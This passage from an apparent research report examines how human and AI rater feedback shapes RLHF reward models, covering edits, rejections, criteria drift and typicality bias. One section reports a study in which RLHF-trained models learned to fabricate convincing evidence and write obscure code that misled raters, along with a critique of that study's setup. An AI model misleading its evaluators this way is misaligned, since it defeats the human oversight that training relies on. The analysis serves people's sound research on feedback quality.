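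Raters who write their own prompts have some control over which responses they see. A policy that has almost stopped asking clarifying questions may still ask one when a request is extremely vague. In the two-style example at β = 0.1, only 1 pair in 75 contains both styles, but the share rises to nearly 1 in 3 on prompts so vague that the policy asks a question 20% of the time. The reward model must then generalize from these prompts to requests that are only slightly vague, which may not work.

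Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and made the prompts more complex as the model improved, to target areas where it lagged. Meta also drew the two responses in each pair from different models, partly for variety. But harder prompts help only with weaknesses that somebody has noticed, and a quality missing from every response is easy to overlook.

A rater can also refuse to choose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, gives raters seven options. Six rank the two responses, and the seventh is "Neither response is valid". This last option can show that both responses are bad, which a ranking cannot, but it doesn't show what they lack. A developer could treat a rejection as a loss for both responses against an imaginary acceptable response with a fixed score. This would lower the scores of responses that the reward model overrates, much as a disappointed consumer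 lowers their opinion of a product.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* does not use rejections in this way. It had three to five annotators judge each pair and removed the pair if even one annotator rejected both responses. This is a reasonable way to clean a dataset, but it may remove the prompts on which the models most need a different kind of answer.

Meta had a similar problem when it used earlier versions of Llama 3 to filter code examples for training the model. These judges marked each example for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with full marks. Benchmark results initially fell, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. The examples trained the policy directly rather than a reward model, but they suggest that rejections are better used to identify prompts that need a new answer.

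Raters also need a way to say that they don't know. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends a "cannot judge" option, because a forced choice can hide the rater's uncertainty. This option should be separate from the one for rejecting both responses, because a judgment that both are bad is useful for training the reward model even when uncertainty about which is better may not be.

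### Edits and new responses

After choosing a response, Llama 3's annotators could improve it by rewriting it or telling the model what to change. The reward model then learned from a ranking that put the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta says only that "a portion" of its data had three responses, so it is hard to judge how much the edits contributed.

A rater who edits a response can write something the policy would rarely produce. In the two-style example at β = 0.05, it takes about 705,000 comparisons to collect 64 pairs that contain both styles. If 1 rater in 100 rewrote a full answer as a clarifying question, 6,400 judgements would be enough.

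An edit can also make it easier to assign credit. Two sampled responses usually differ in many ways. If a rater adds a question to an answer and changes nothing else, the reward model can learn about that trait alone from the two versions, like a consumer who tries one good at a time.

When raters edit a response, the edited version is always recorded as better than the original, which can mislead the reward model. Suppose raters would choose a clarifying question half the time and a full answer the other half. When the policy gives a full answer, raters who want a question rewrite it as one, and the others leave it alone. Every recorded pair with both styles then favors the question, so the reward model can always fit these data better by widening the score gap between the two styles. Developers could correct this by asking other raters to compare the original with the edit, without telling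 them which is which.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe a much larger editing project at Nvidia. More than 7,000 annotators took part across the whole project. Some wrote feedback on responses from a range of models, and a separate group edited the responses to address it. The dataset contains feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. Edited coding answers were 782 characters (about 35%) longer on average. The researchers think that editors added comments, explanations and special cases, such as making a program work on Windows. A rater who only chooses between two incomplete programs can't supply this kind of missing content, though a reward model might also learn from these edits that longer code is better.

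Editing rules can exclude the largest improvements. Wang and colleagues excluded responses from editing if most annotators had called them "not helpful", because these needed complete rewriting. *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of model responses edited by experts, recommended changing 20–40% of each response and let editors skip those that needed major work. Rules like these would discourage editors from turning a long guess into a one-line question, because that replaces the whole response.

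Reading the policy's response first may also influence what people write. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback, warns that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first, can affect people's corrections. It adds that people who see a text on its own may fail to think of better alternatives. People who write a response from scratch don't start from the policy's wording. When Meta recruited annotators for Llama 2, it tested applicants' writing by asking them to answer at least 6 of 18 prompts themselves (*Llama 2*). Developers usually train the policy to imitate responses that people write, but they could also ask raters to compare these with the policy's own.

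### Explanations and guidelines

The reward model's developers can learn from a written explanation which trait decided a choice, and raters can use it to mention traits that neither response has. Some participants in *Community Alignment* explained their choices, and *HelpSteer3* asked for 50 to 250 words on each response, starting with how helpful it was on a five-step scale.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such feedback helps a model edit responses. They trained one editing model on human edits and the feedback behind them, and another on the edits alone. The first model received new feedback from a third model trained to imitate the annotators. All three benchmarks in the table measure the quality of the final response.

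| Response | AlpacaEval 2 (easy prompts) | MT Bench (medium) | Arena Hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Edited without feedback | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Edited with feedback | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

Feedback helped only on the hard prompts, where editing without it was no better than leaving the response alone. The Arena Hard scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so even this advantage is uncertain. The experiment also concerns improving responses at the time of use, so it doesn't show that a reward model would learn faster from explanations.

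People's explanations for their choices may not describe their real reasons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then justify their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

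This result casts more doubt on the participants' explanations than on their choices. They chose before the swap, so failing to notice it doesn't show that they chose carelessly. Some justifications matched the response the person had chosen rather than the one displayed. But explanations for swapped responses were as long as those for unswapped ones and took as long to write, so a developer could not easily have filtered them out.

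Guidelines can direct raters' attention to a quality that no response has shown yet. For example, *HelpSteer3* encouraged annotators to check whether code had enough comments. If neither program has comments, this instruction can't affect a choice between them, but it can affect a rating, a written criticism or an edit. A guideline about clarifying questions would work the same way.

Guidelines mostly pass on what the developers already know. For Llama 2, Meta accepted only annotators who agreed with its own team on more than 26 of 31 test questions about answer quality. Such a test improves consistency, but it may also exclude people who would have pointed out a quality the team had missed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that raters can interpret a word like "helpful" in different ways, so vague guidelines can make ratings less consistent.

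### A laboratory is not a seller

A laboratory gains little from a reward model that stays wrong, but a seller can profit when a customer stays wrong. Della Lena and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which supplied Internet Explorer with Windows in the late 1990s. Customers had less experience of competing browsers, such as Netscape Navigator, and so had less chance to learn whether they preferred them.

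This difference in motive rules out only part of the consumer result. A laboratory that knew its reward model's errors would correct them rather than hide them by making them cancel out. But popularity-biased bundles slow learning regardless of what the provider intends, because the effect depends only on which combinations appeared and how often.

A laboratory's good motives matter more once someone finds the problem. It can then pay for edits or sample from an older policy without losing sales. Its motives may still be mixed, particularly if it also trains on the reactions of users it wants to keep.

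### Standards that form while people read

Edits and explanations help only if raters know what they want, and raters often find that out by reading responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they used a tool for evaluating outputs. In the main task, a model extracted names from 100 tweets. The professionals set criteria for good outputs, with suggestions from GPT-4, and graded outputs as good or bad.

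The researchers observed what they call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's behaviour. For example, two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model failed, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant said about a different rule, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

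Raters resemble consumers in that what they have seen can limit what they know they want. A rater who has never seen an assistant ask a good clarifying question may not know that she would like one, and then she won't write one either. A rater's standards can also drift as she reads the policy's outputs. Discovering a new fault gives the reward model better information, but relaxing a standard because the policy keeps failing to meet it builds the policy's habits into the standard. Comparisons offer some protection against relaxed standards, since a standard relaxed equally for both responses may not change which one wins.

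This was a small study of GPT-4-era tools, and it did not test whether the later criteria were better. A follow-up the same year, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found that domain experts, ordinary users and language models all changed their criteria after seeing outputs. Some themes became less common, perhaps because the outputs had narrowed people's attention. The paper raises the question of whether this is real drift or overfitting, in which people adapt too closely to the examples they saw. Asking raters what they want before and after they read any outputs would at least record which wishes had disappeared.

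*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes how raters may form a preference on the spot, based on whichever quality stands out, when responses have both strengths and weaknesses. If the policy's responses differ mainly in tone, tone will probably stand out, even to a rater who would care more about the missing question.

### A taste for familiar text

Consumers in the economic model have fixed tastes that do not depend on what is popular. Raters seem to like familiar text for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as a bonus in the reward:

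reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the response under a base model) + noise

A base model has learned only to predict text, so the probability it gives a response measures how typical the response is. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful responses.

The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, an older dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When one response was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one about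 54–62% of the time.

A modest preference of this kind can have a large effect on the policy. Odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward advantage of 0.35. For two equally useful styles and a β of 0.1, the exact solution would make the ratio of the more typical style to the less typical one 33 times what it was under the reference policy.

Zhang and colleagues express the same effect by raising each response's reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Their estimate of 0.57 for α is based on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 200-token responses, the equivalent exponent is only about 1.03, not the 6.7 that substituting 0.57 directly would give. Whole responses differ so much in probability that even this exponent produces the 33-fold change.

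*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if raters really prefer familiar text, a perfectly accurate reward model will too. This typicality bias is therefore not exposure bias in the reward model. But an accurate reward model can still make a style rare, as with the religious replies that 40% of people preferred, and later errors about that style can then be harder to correct.

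Some of the measured preference may reflect quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that very improbable text is often defective, and pairs with equal correctness can still differ in clarity or coherence. The estimates also don't show that reading a policy's outputs makes people like its style. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as one possible cause of typicality bias. But they measured how typical each response was for a base model, not how many similar responses the rater had read. Comparing raters' choices early and late in a long series of on-policy comparisons would test the effect of exposure more directly.

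As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses and the probability of each. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those requested one at a time. They could give raters more contrast, as could the sets of four responses that a model writes together, but Zhang and colleagues leave the use of this method in reinforcement learning to future work.

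### Errors that raters miss

Overrated behaviour seems fairly easy to correct if raters can recognise it, because they see plenty of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether raters can recognise it, using two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by 2026 standards. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs.

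The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests people usually wrote, and used no learned reward model.

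| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved more of their outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write programs that were harder to read. The raters had not become less careful. Those judging programs made more mistakes on the trained model's work even though they spent slightly longer on it.

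The training set-up probably explains much of this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique presented at a 2026 conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that the policy was given only the first part of each passage in the question-answering task. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so neither model could learn much about which answers were correct, but the policy could still learn to sound convincing.

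Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the learned reward rose. The original code had also cut short about a third of the programming model's prompts, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human study.

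Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people can accept wrong answers more often when a model has learned to be persuasive. But the measurements are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy and reward model have the information they need. For exposure bias, this means that frequent exposure corrects an overrated behaviour only if raters can see what is wrong with it.

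Consumers have an advantage over raters because they experience the results of their choices, while a rater who approves a faulty program seldom has to use it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that feedback on results helps. Its participants received feedback over four practice trials with an AI adviser. When they disagreed with an unhelpful adviser, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first trial and 35% in the fourth. A helpful adviser's rate rose from 80% to 95%. Yet on the final trial after the practice, the unhelpful adviser still persuaded 61%, so a few experiences of bad advice may not protect people for long.

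### AI raters

Many recent datasets rely on AI raters, which usually only choose between the responses they receive. The rater is still separate from the reward model it helps to train, since a large model may encode far more information about good answers than the reward model does. But if developers record only the rater's choices, that information can affect the reward model only through those choices, as with a human rater who gives no explanation.

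Guidelines are the easiest thing to carry over from human to AI raters. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI raters received nearly the same instructions as human annotators, minus the part on using language models and, if the rater couldn't browse, the part on searching the web. They also received up to eight examples and, for each prompt, a list of qualities the response should have. Even if both responses lack a listed quality, the rater still has to pick one.

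AI raters could also reject, criticise and edit responses much more cheaply than people, but the results depend on what the raters have learned. When Wang and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model to criticise and revise its own answers, its Arena Hard score fell slightly, from 85.0 to 84.6. Using separate feedback and editing models trained on human examples raised the score to 87.0. Without that training, the critic often asked for more detail, and the revised answers were about 60% longer than the originals. A critic with that habit would be unlikely to propose a short clarifying question.

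Written reasons from AI raters are also unreliable. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when it could not consult its earlier reasoning. Under explicit social pressure to change their minds, the models typically did so about 91% of the time.

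The models were more easily misled when their original preference was weak, which matters for policies whose responses have become alike. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on comparisons with some labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

AI raters, like human raters, prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues found this preference in four additional datasets, one of which was labeled by GPT-4. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that a model's apparent preference for its own writing is actually a preference for text it finds easy to predict. More encouragingly, the paper also found that training after the base-model stage made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preference for predictable writing as judges. So if a developer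 used each new model as the next rater, the rater's taste would not necessarily narrow as fast as the policy's responses.

An AI rater could write a third response for every pair, and other raters could compare it with the first two. This would help if the policy had dropped a style that the AI rater still used. It would help much less with the traditional and survival values that all 21 models in the five-country survey seldom expressed by default, unless developers instructed the rater to vary its responses. Developers would still need people who can write responses with qualities that neither the models nor the instructions supply.
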